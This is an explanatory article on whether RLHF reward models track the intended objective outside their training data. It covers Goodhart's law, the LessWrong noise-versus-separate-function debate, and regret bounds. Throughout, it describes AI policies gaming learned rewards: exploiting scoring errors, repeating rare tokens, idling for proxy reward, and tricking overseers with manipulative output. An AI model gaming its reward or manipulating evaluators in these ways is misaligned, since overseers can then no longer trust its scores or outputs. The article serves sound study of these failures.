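# Do reward models approximate the intended objective outside their training distribution?

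## What a reward model is and why its training data do not cover its use

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Given a question and a chatbot's answer, it returns a single number, which is ideally higher for answers that people would judge better. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, or have it produce many answers and keep the one with the top score. Training a chatbot with a reward model learned from human judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and treats it as one stage in the longer process that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

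Reward models are used because nobody can write down the goal of most tasks as a formula. Chess is an easy case. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. There is no such formula for the quality of a news summary. Researchers long evaluated summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) calls it a rough proxy for the quality people care about. Most people can read two summaries and say which is better, however, and a reward model is trained on many such comparisons to score summaries.

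A reward model is trained on verdicts about one collection of outputs, but developers then apply its score to another. Much of the debate over reward models concerns how far developers can trust the score on the second collection.

### Learning a score from comparisons

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task. They then sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and ask which answer in each pair is better. In an early application to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked hired labellers to pick the best of four texts (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The team had tried asking for absolute ratings, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

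To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. With r(a) for the score of answer a, the formula is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

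The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks a is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example above, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked a and 1.31 if the labeller picked b, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

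The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73%. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the data also do not determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another. Adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's own outputs. On that scale, a score of 5 is five standard deviations above the starting model's average, and labellers have seen very few answers in that range.

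The labels are noisy too. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Bradley–Terry treats such disagreement as random error around a single underlying score, and random error averages out with enough data. But this applies only to the kinds of output that labellers compared. The loss has no term for any other output, so the scores of other outputs depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

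### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way is best-of-N sampling. The developer draws N answers from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the top one. The model doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from its usual output. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^N, or about 3% at N = 5.

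Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far such a procedure has moved from the starting model. If ρ is the starting model's distribution over answers and π is the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over answers y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when π often produces answers that were rare under ρ. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which many earlier papers used as the exact value, is only an upper bound and sometimes a loose one. In their two-output example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes.

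The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this can wreck the model's prose, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for prompt x and answer y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

The second term's average over the new model's answers is β times the KL divergence, which is why the term is called the "KL penalty". β sets how much the score must rise to offset a given divergence.

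The best policy under this objective has π(y|x) proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. This happens whether the gap reflects real quality or a mistake in the reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors made in pooling different annotators' judgements can look minor while the reward model is being trained and become large once a policy is optimised against it.

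Reinforcement learning also tends to go further than best-of-N. Lambert notes that the KL divergence it runs up is typically much higher.

### How optimisation leaves the labelled data behind

Both methods look for the highest-scoring outputs, which are rare in samples from the starting model. In their experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 comparisons of four texts each, or 20,000 texts. A text is "extreme" here if its score falls in the top 0.01% of what the starting model would write for that prompt. If all 20,000 texts came from the starting model, about two would be extreme. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 returns an extreme text 63% of the time. The reward model's scores therefore matter most for texts on which it has had almost no training.

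Few developers sample 10,000 answers to a question, but reinforcement learning can find unusual high-scoring answers without that many samples per question. Each update makes somewhat unusual high-scoring answers more common, and the next update starts from the changed policy. After enough updates, the policy can produce answers that the starting model would almost never have written. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) because reward-model training accidentally gave them high scores. A labeller would reject such an answer at once, but no labeller would have seen one if the starting model never wrote anything like it.

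This problem can arise even with a careful developer and a good data set. Ziegler and colleagues described it in 2019 and proposed two remedies. They wrote that if the trained policy is very different from the starting one, there is "a large distributional shift" between the samples the reward model learned from and the samples it has to score.

One justification for the KL penalty is that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. This works to the extent that staying close to the starting model also keeps the policy close to the labelled data, which is a reasonable assumption when that data came from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, in its summary of the standard recipe, says the penalty prevents both distributional shift and overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert regards overoptimisation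 as unavoidable with a learned reward and thinks the penalty only reduces it. The formula for the best policy supports Lambert's view. The penalty limits how much a scoring error affects the policy but doesn't correct the error, so at any finite β, an answer whose score is too high is still more likely than it would be with the correct score.

The other remedy was to keep labelling. In the online version of their method, Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons from the policy as it changed and retrained the reward model 19 times. This helped considerably with summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the style tasks it made no visible difference, with labellers splitting 50–50 on sentiment and 52–48 on descriptiveness. Distributional shift therefore does not always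 do damage. Positive sentiment may be simple enough for a reward model to score correctly even on unfamiliar text, while accuracy may not be. Ziegler and colleagues suggest something similar when they point out that the style tasks need very little data.

### The objective, the proxy and the error between them

Let V be the intended objective, which is what the designers actually want, treated for the sake of argument as a function that scores every outcome. Let U be the proxy, the function that the system optimises in place of V. Here, U is usually the reward model. The error term is X = U − V, so U = V + X.

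This equation is true by definition, since any two functions on the same outcomes have a difference. It does not imply that X is small or random. (Subtracting the functions also requires a common scale, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of U.) The disagreement is over how X behaves, particularly on outcomes that the training data left out.

X can ruin a policy even when every label is sensible. Van Roy describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared short clips of play, and a reward model was trained on their choices. The resulting policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to people choosing clips partly for where they seem to lead. A clip that ends near the key looks promising, and the fitted reward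 model assigns the position itself the value of what should come next. U therefore rewarded not only getting the key, as V does, but also standing near it.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

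That sentence covers several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguished four, and he and David Manheim then worked them out more formally. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a short announcement of that work, defines all four in terms of U and V and illustrates them with examples about height and basketball.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Selecting for a high U also selects for a high X, so the selected outcome's V tends to be lower than its U suggests. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who may be only six foot three. If V and X are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, an outcome whose U is 4 above average has, on average, a V only 2 above average, though a higher U still means a higher expected V. Manheim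 and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when very high values of U occur only in circumstances unlike those in which people observed the link between U and V. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, as when someone fits a straight line to a nearly straight section of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. They connect extremal Goodhart to the statistical problem of out-of-sample prediction, which a reward model faces under heavy optimisation.

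In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal, but increasing the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, someone who notices that good basketball players are tall might take up basketball to grow taller. Similarly, a chatbot might pad its answers because thorough answers tend to be long.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, who learns what the measure is and games it. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

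The kinds often occur together, and a fall in V is not enough to show which one is causing it. For reward models, the dispute is mostly between the regressional and the extremal kind, because they have very different implications for whether to keep increasing U. The question is whether, when optimisation produces outputs that nobody labelled, the reward model's score is still the intended objective plus a well-behaved error, or a separate function that agreed with the objective only on the kinds of output that people had compared.

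## The two pictures and what each predicts

Both answers appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. The discussion began with a dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, in which Eli Tyre questioned the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that optimising an AI for human ratings is lethal because raters make systematic errors. Tyre agreed that raters make these errors, but he expected a slightly wrong reward model to cause a small loss of value, and he didn't see why the result would be a catastrophe.

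Wentworth agreed that a reward model can be a little off as long as it is "approximately-correct everywhere", but he thought human ratings fail that condition badly in many situations. He saw Goodhart's law as a problem of generalisation, not approximation. A short proof supports him: if the proxy U is within ε of the intended objective V on every outcome, the outcome with the highest U has a V within 2ε of the best possible. The damage comes from regions where U and V differ greatly. Elsewhere he gave the example of British officials who wanted fewer snakes and paid for dead ones, until people began to farm snakes. Soviet planners who rewarded factories for the number of nails they made got huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. Wentworth did allow that U can sometimes be badly wrong about outcomes that both functions rate very low, since optimisation is unlikely to lead to them.

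Tyre objected with an example from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximise the number of pages he read per day, and he predictably drifted towards lighter, faster books. He got very little of what he cared about, yet light novels are ordinary books, not exotic cases to which the metric failed to generalise.

Wentworth's condition covers this case, because pages per day greatly overrates light books. But the example shows that a proxy can have large errors close to the starting distribution. Wahi (2026) makes the same point about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and adds that optimisation then only has to shift probability onto those errors. Wahi reports one case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision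 at identifying defects did not change.

Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, disputed "approximately-correct everywhere" in the comments. He wrote the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the intended objective and X is the error, and argued that even very large errors can be harmless, depending on how quickly extreme values become rare. They do so at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. If very high values of V are easier to find than very high values of X, selecting harder for U yields more and more V. The same holds if V and X are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and Drake Thomas had proved theorems to this effect, which they introduced in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023).

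In *All of dxu's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, the commenter dxu rejected the equation U = V + X because it suggests that some of V survives "inside" U everywhere and that the error X merely perturbs it. With a real misspecification, dxu expected none of V to survive. If U and V are two arbitrary functions and X is their difference, then where U peaks, X is probably large and V probably isn't. On this view, the reward model is a separate function whose agreement with V in training is "in some sense coincidental", and the two are basically unrelated out of distribution.

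Kwa conceded that independence was probably the weakest of his assumptions but defended the framing. He replied that U and V shouldn't be modeled as two arbitrary functions, because developers train U to approximate V, so the two agree because of real features of the data. He added that X can represent parts of V that U misses, perhaps because they never came up in training, and parts of U that don't belong to V, such as ways to trick the overseer.

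Kwa is right that the agreement is not a coincidence, but agreement that has a good explanation can still fail to carry over to new cases, which is all the separate-function picture requires. For instance, a reward model that has learned to score length tracks quality only until the policy starts padding its answers.

### The equation is empty without a claim about the error

U = V + X is true by definition, so it holds even if V is the quality of a summary and U is the number of commas in it. Kwa and Drake Thomas acknowledge in their post that X "could be a sort of unnatural construction", and in the comments one of them calls the equation more of a notational choice than an assumption.

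The noise picture is therefore a substantive claim only if it assumes something about X. The strongest such assumption is that X is bounded by some small number everywhere, which Wentworth's proof needs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects this assumption for practical use, finding that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

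Independence allows large errors but requires them to have the same distribution for excellent and terrible outputs. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, the reviewer wrote, but the link between judgement and quality breaks down completely if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and that error doesn't look like random noise.

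Kwa suggested that proofs might survive if independence were weakened to unbiasedness, which requires only that the errors average zero at each level of V. A counterexample on the page of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough by itself. Suppose V is normal with standard deviation 1, and X has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Hard selection for U then returns almost only outputs with V between −1 and 1, because a high score comes far more often from a large error than from a high V. If outputs with V above 1 had errors of the same size, expected V would rise without limit. Making the reward model *more* accurate on the best outputs prevents that rise, because those outputs can no longer be overestimated.

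Kwa's own reading of X also gives a reason to doubt that V and X are independent. Suppose V = a + b and U = a + c, where a is what the reward model gets right, b is something people care about that never varied in the training data, and c is something that raises the score for no good reason. Then X = U − V = c − b. If a, b and c are independent, c doesn't violate the assumption. But b raises V and lowers X, so wherever b varies, V and X are dependent, and U underrates the outputs that do well on b.

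For example, suppose that in training a has variance 1, b has variance 0 and c has variance 0.25. U and V then have a correlation of 0.89. On outputs where b and c each have variance 4, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though the formulas for U and V are the same. If a stops mattering altogether, the result is dxu's picture. If a still accounts for most of the variation, the result is close to Kwa's. The two pictures are therefore the ends of a scale, and finding where a particular reward model falls on it requires measurement.

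### Where the predictions come apart

The table takes the noise picture in the form that Kwa defended, with light-tailed errors that are independent of V.

| Measurement | Noise picture | Separate-function picture |
|---|---|---|
| Size of X under optimisation pressure | Grows, and V grows too | Grows about as fast as U, while V stalls or falls |
| Correlation of X with V | Same as in training | More negative than in training |
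| Agreement between separately trained reward models | Persists on unfamiliar outputs | Weakens on unfamiliar outputs |
| True score as optimisation continues | Keeps rising, more slowly than the proxy | Peaks, and may end below its starting value |
| More labels on the same kind of output | Shrink the error everywhere | Shrink the error only on similar outputs |
| Outputs with the very highest scores | Good, but overrated | Often strange or plainly bad |

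A large X counts against only the bounded version of the noise picture, and as Wahi points out, it does no harm if it is the same for every output. The useful quantity is how much V rises on average with each additional point of U. If V and X are independent and normal with equal spread, V rises by half a point, as in regressional Goodhart. If U and V are unrelated, V does not rise at all.

dxu's argument also has a gap. X is probably large where U peaks, and dxu inferred from this that X and V are not independent. The conclusion is correct for two unrelated functions, but heavy-tailed noise that is independent of V also produces a huge X and an ordinary V where U peaks. We therefore can't distinguish a separate function from heavy-tailed noise by measuring X there.

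The two pictures predict different correlations between the error X = U − V and V, where U is the reward model's score and V is the output's true quality. If the errors are independent of V, the correlation is zero. If U and V are unrelated, cov(U, V) is zero, so the covariance of X and V is −var(V), and the correlation is about −0.71 when U and V have equal spread. The correlation is negative because a score that ignores quality underrates the best outputs and overrates the worst.

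Two mistakes would spoil this measurement. The first is failing to fix the scale of U. If U = 2V, then X = V and the correlation is perfectly positive, even though U ranks everything correctly. An experimenter has to fix the scale on the training distribution and then look for a change outside it. The second is measuring the correlation on outputs that were all selected for the same high score. If U is constant, X is that constant minus V, so the correlation is −1 under either picture.

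For the agreement test, suppose a team trains ten reward models on the same comparisons and varies only the random starting weights. If each model is V plus its own independent noise, the ten still agree about large differences in V, and averaging them cuts the error variance to a tenth. But the data may underspecify the function, meaning that many functions fit the data equally well and differ elsewhere. The ten models then agree on familiar outputs but disagree on unfamiliar ones.

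Disagreement among the ten reward models is good evidence for the separate-function picture, but agreement is weaker evidence against it, because all ten may have learned to reward length. Averaging the models would not remove a shared error like this. If the shared error has variance S and each model's independent error has variance P, the average of k models has error variance S + P/k.

The curve of the true score, V, is the most familiar of these measurements, and it is easy to read too much into it. Independent heavy-tailed noise can also make V rise, peak and sink back towards its starting average. But it can't push V below that average, at least if optimisation works like selection for high U, because a higher V always makes a high U more likely. A fall below the starting average is therefore more informative. Laidlaw and colleagues report such falls in traffic control, pandemic mitigation,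 blood glucose regulation and RLHF. These cases are strong evidence against independence but not a refutation, because reinforcement learning is not simply selection, as Kwa and Drake Thomas say of their own model. A curve that keeps rising is less conclusive. Drawing on earlier work, Wahi lists steady improvement, immediate decline and decline followed by recovery as further possibilities, all with an imperfect proxy.

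More data should help under both pictures, but only under the noise picture should extra comparisons of ordinary answers make the scores of strange ones more accurate. A test would hold the number of labels fixed and vary which outputs they cover. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this with online training, which produced a clear gain on summaries and none on style. The difference suggests that the answer depends on the task.

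Tyre hoped that a large amount of data would help. He imagined giving an AI a trillion varied examples of happy situations, which would only have to "bound a volume" in the space of values, not pick out a single point. The AI might count uploaded minds as happy people, which Tyre could accept, but he would be horrified by unconscious replicas going through the motions of having fun. He thought enough examples might settle every question like the one about replicas and leave open only questions like the one about uploads. Wentworth replied that an AI would probably form a human-like concept of happiness with far less data. He worried that training on ratings would make the AI pursue the rating process instead of the concept, and that more ratings from the same process wouldn't fix this.

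The easiest test is to read the highest-scoring outputs. If the reward model's errors are independent, light-tailed noise, these outputs should be good, but if the noise is heavy-tailed, they should be no better or worse on average than what the starting model writes. If the reward model is instead a separate function, its peak could be anywhere, and is likely to be junk because most possible strings of text are gibberish. The repeated rare tokens that Lambert describes look like such junk. The test also depends on how far the search goes. Best-of-16 returns only texts that the starting model is fairly likely to write, and the reward model should do well on those even under the separate-function picture.

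### Positions in between

Few researchers hold either view in its pure form. Kwa and Drake Thomas set out to model regressional Goodhart, but one of them wrote in a reply under their post that "extremal Goodhart is overall more important". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later tested several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future sources of reward might not be.

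*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the question as one of degree. It defines a "generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's outputs. A gap by itself doesn't refute the noise picture. If the policy has become uniformly good, its outputs are closer in quality, and the same amount of noise will reverse more of the comparisons.

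Laidlaw and colleagues draw more on the separate-function picture. They define a proxy as a reward function that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as usual. The definition doesn't limit the proxy's error on states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits. They still prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward if training penalizes moving away from the base policy. A stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty.

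They recommend penalising the χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1, while the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. A behaviour that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 1,000 in the χ² average and 6.9 in the KL average. They apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. The guarantee has a limitation, as a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out: the new policy can't make any state exponentially more likely than the base policy does, so the method is probably useful only if the base policy is already capable.

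*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition but doesn't rely on any single proxy. It trains the policy against all reward functions that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. This allows for dxu's point that agreement in training leaves many reward functions possible, and uses the correlation to limit which ones the policy has to guard against.

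*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training, and finds that scoring a bad output too highly can cause harm even if the best output still scores higher. Suppose the policy's outputs average a score of 0.2, the best output scores 1, and a bad output scores 0.6. A perfect optimiser would end up at the best output. But the bad output scores above the average, so training makes it more likely at first, and if it was initially more common than the best output, the policy can stall there. Once the policy's average exceeds 0.6, the same error no longer does this damage, so the harm depends on the state of the policy as well as on the error.

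## Theory: which kinds of closeness guarantee good results

A reward model U can be close to the intended objective V in several senses, some of which guarantee far more than others. If U is approximately right everywhere, as Wentworth required, then maximising it gives a good result. Developers can't check that condition, but they can measure U's average error on a set of test cases. A low average error guarantees little about a policy that leads to situations unlike those cases.

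### A small error everywhere

Suppose U is within ε of V on every outcome. Let a be the outcome with the highest U and b the outcome with the highest V. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no outcome has a higher U than a. Choosing by U therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can be arbitrarily close to 2ε. This happens when U is ε too low for the best outcome and ε too high for another that is slightly less than 2ε worse. The argument also covers policies that randomise, because an average of errors no larger than ε is no larger than ε.

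Adding a constant to U doesn't change which outcome scores highest, so only the spread of the error matters. If U − V lies between 5 and 5.2 everywhere, the loss is at most 0.2.

Many tasks give a reward at each step. Researchers usually add up these rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If U is within ε of V at every step, the two totals differ by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) under any policy. A policy that maximises total U therefore achieves a total V within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

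At γ = 0.99, this bound is 200ε. A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a paper of the same name, called it "horrible". The bound looks bad partly because of scale. If the reward at each step can be anywhere from 0 to 1, totals run up to 100, and a loss of 200ε is 2ε of that range. The bound is a real worry when the true reward is rare. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 1, once, and nothing else gives any, but U adds 0.011 for every step spent idling. Idling forever then scores 0.011/0.01 = 1.1 under U, which is more than finishing scores. The best policy under U therefore never does the task, even though the error never exceeds 0.011 at any step.

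### A small error on average

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely outcomes whose V lies between 0 and 1. U equals V for 999 of them. The last has a V of 0 and a U of 10. The mean error is only 10/1,000 = 0.01, but a maximiser picks the last outcome because it has the highest U, and gets the lowest V available. The 2ε argument still holds, but ε is 10, so it only limits the loss to 20, which is no use because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

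Testing wouldn't reliably catch this. A random sample of 200 outcomes would leave out the bad one 82% of the time, and the measured error would then be exactly zero.

The mean error does tell us something about policies that resemble the test data. Let ρ be the distribution that the data came from and π the policy's distribution, and let C be the largest value of π(x)/ρ(x) over all outcomes x. Then the policy's average error is

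Σ π(x)|X(x)| = Σ ρ(x) · (π(x)/ρ(x)) · |X(x)| ≤ C × (average error on the data).

The ratio C measures coverage, and it is small if the data contain plenty of whatever the policy does. For best-of-N sampling, C is at most N, because each of the N draws has probability ρ(x) of being x. In the example, best-of-16 therefore has an average error of at most 0.16. A policy that always picks the bad outcome has C = 1,000, and the bound equals its true error of 10.

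To bound the loss, we have to apply this twice. Suppose the average error on the data is δ, and training finds a policy that scores at least as well under U as some good policy we had hoped for. The trained policy's V is then at most (C₁ + C₂)δ below the good policy's, where C₁ is the ratio for the good policy and C₂ the ratio for the trained one. The data must cover the good policy so that U doesn't score it too low, and the trained policy so that U doesn't score it too high. The second requirement is harder to meet because nobody knows before training which policy it will produce, so a guarantee made in advance has to cover every policy that training might produce.

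A developer can drop the second requirement by maximising a cautious score L that never exceeds V. If the trained policy's L is at least as high as the good policy's L, then the trained policy's V is also at least that high. The loss is then at most the amount by which L underrates the good policy, whatever the data contain elsewhere. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that with the cautious, or pessimistic, method, the data need to cover only one policy instead of all of them. But this method needs an upper limit, set in advance, on how badly the chosen class of reward functions can fit the truth, and a worst-case limit may be too loose to help. A developer who could set a tight limit on the error in unfamiliar regions would already have solved much of the original problem.

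Some coverage is necessary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. If the coverage ratio for the best policy is finite, an algorithm with enough data can find a policy arbitrarily close to it, but if the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee better results than the recorded behaviour.

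However, data can provide coverage without including a label for every kind of output. Suppose V is a weighted sum of length and accuracy. Ratings of a short accurate answer, a short inaccurate one and a long inaccurate one are enough to calculate the score of a long accurate answer that nobody has rated. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proves guarantees of this sort, which require the data to cover only the directions of variation that the best policy uses. If the data miss one of those directions, no choice of which outputs to label can make up for it.

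This is the best theoretical case for expecting a reward model to work out of distribution, but it depends on V having the assumed form. If length stops helping beyond 500 words and all the rated answers were shorter than that, the weighted sum will fit the ratings perfectly but be wrong for answers over 500 words.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret from training on a cheap judge that developers correct with a limited number of trusted labels. The bound depends on the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution and on a coverage factor. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large if the policy often produces outputs that the labelled distribution almost never contains. The proposed method therefore focuses on choosing which outputs to label.

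### When low training error allows high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the general case of this gap between error and regret. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low expected error on the data distribution but a policy that is optimal for it does badly under V. They measure regret as a share of the difference in performance between the best and worst policies.

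They show that a low enough expected error does guarantee low regret, as long as the data distribution gives every possible case some probability. If the rarest case has probability m and the average error is δ, then no single error can exceed δ/m, so the 2ε argument limits the regret to 2δ/m. A similar argument works with a penalty for leaving the starting policy, since the penalty is the same whether the policy is optimised for U or V.

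For language models, m is impractically small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about 10^−470. No data set will reduce the average error to that level.

For any fixed expected error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1, and some bad behaviour makes up a share q of the data. A reward model that is right about everything else and scores this behaviour just above 1 has an average error of at most slightly more than q. So if developers accept any reward model with an error below 1%, they can't rule out one that prefers a bad behaviour found in 0.5% of the data. Better data may not fix this, because if there are 1,000 separate ways to behave badly, at least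 one must make up 0.1% of the data or less, however the developers collect it.

These results show that a reward model with a low test error could still be disastrous, but they don't show whether ordinary training tends to produce such a model. A network that has learned to score 99.5% of behaviour correctly may well score the rest correctly too, but that depends on how networks generalise, which the test error alone can't establish.

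Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems persist with the penalties used in RLHF. Under a KL penalty, the best policy π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(U/β), where ρ is the starting model, U is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose every answer to a prompt has U = 1 and true reward V = 1, except for one bad answer with V = 0, which the starting model gives one time in a million. If the bad answer has U = 2.84, the average error over the starting model's answers is only about three millionths, but with β = 0.1 the best penalised policy gives the bad answer 99% of the time.

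Making the bad answer rarer does little to protect the policy. If the answer is ten times rarer, it contributes a tenth as much to the average error, but U has to overrate it by only another 0.23 to have the same effect on the policy. The overrating needed grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity.

### The angle between two reward functions

Another approach is to ask whether U and V point in roughly the same direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for tasks with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies, called the occupancy measure, is a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair.

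A reward function is a direction in that space, because a policy's total reward is the sum of each pair's frequency times its reward. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the policies that never randomise. To compare U with V, Karwowski and colleagues remove the part of each reward function that no policy can affect and measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies in the same order.

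The geometry explains why V can rise at first and fall later. In a field with straight fences, suppose U increases fastest to the north and V increases fastest 30° east of north. A walker who wants to raise U as fast as possible heads north, and V rises too because the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. Eventually the walker reaches a fence and has to follow it.

- If the fence runs 45° west of north, each metre adds 0.71 to U and 0.26 to V.
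- If it runs 70° west of north, each metre adds 0.34 to U and takes 0.17 from V.

In the second case, U keeps rising while V falls. The functions and the 30° angle between them are the same, but the direction in which the policy can still move has changed. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the gain in U per unit of distance shrinks along the steepest path, so the danger increases with optimisation pressure.

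A developer who knows that the angle is at most θ, but not on which side of U the true objective lies, should therefore stop optimizing once the gain in U per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. When θ is 30°, the threshold is half the maximum. Past the threshold, further optimization would lower at least one objective within angle θ of U. This rule permits the first fence in the example but not the second.

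The rule can forfeit a lot of improvement because it guards against losses under every objective within the angle. If V had pointed 30° *west* of north, each metre along the second fence would have added 0.77 to V, and stopping would have forfeited that gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial worlds, namely grids, trees and randomly connected states. They drew V at random and made proxies by blending it with a second random reward function. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but at an average loss of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The 19.3% figure depends heavily on how they drew the worlds and rewards, and none of the experiments used a reward model learned from human judgements, so the figure does not estimate how often RLHF goes wrong.

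Wentworth objected in a comment on the post that the method assumes what is in doubt. Limiting the angle limits how bad the approximation can be, but he sees Goodhart's law as a failure of generalisation, as in his snake example.

One of the paper's authors largely accepted this. The author explained that the angle weights states and actions as if they came from a uniform distribution, while people usually judge closeness on the behaviour that a particular policy produces. Two reward functions can look very close on that behaviour but be far apart by the paper's measure, as happens in many cases of Goodhart's law. The author defended the uniform distribution by arguing that a small angle requires agreement across most states and actions, so it captures something about generalisation. Another commenter found the choice odd, because U and V might agree on a vast number of improbable states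 and disagree on the few that matter.

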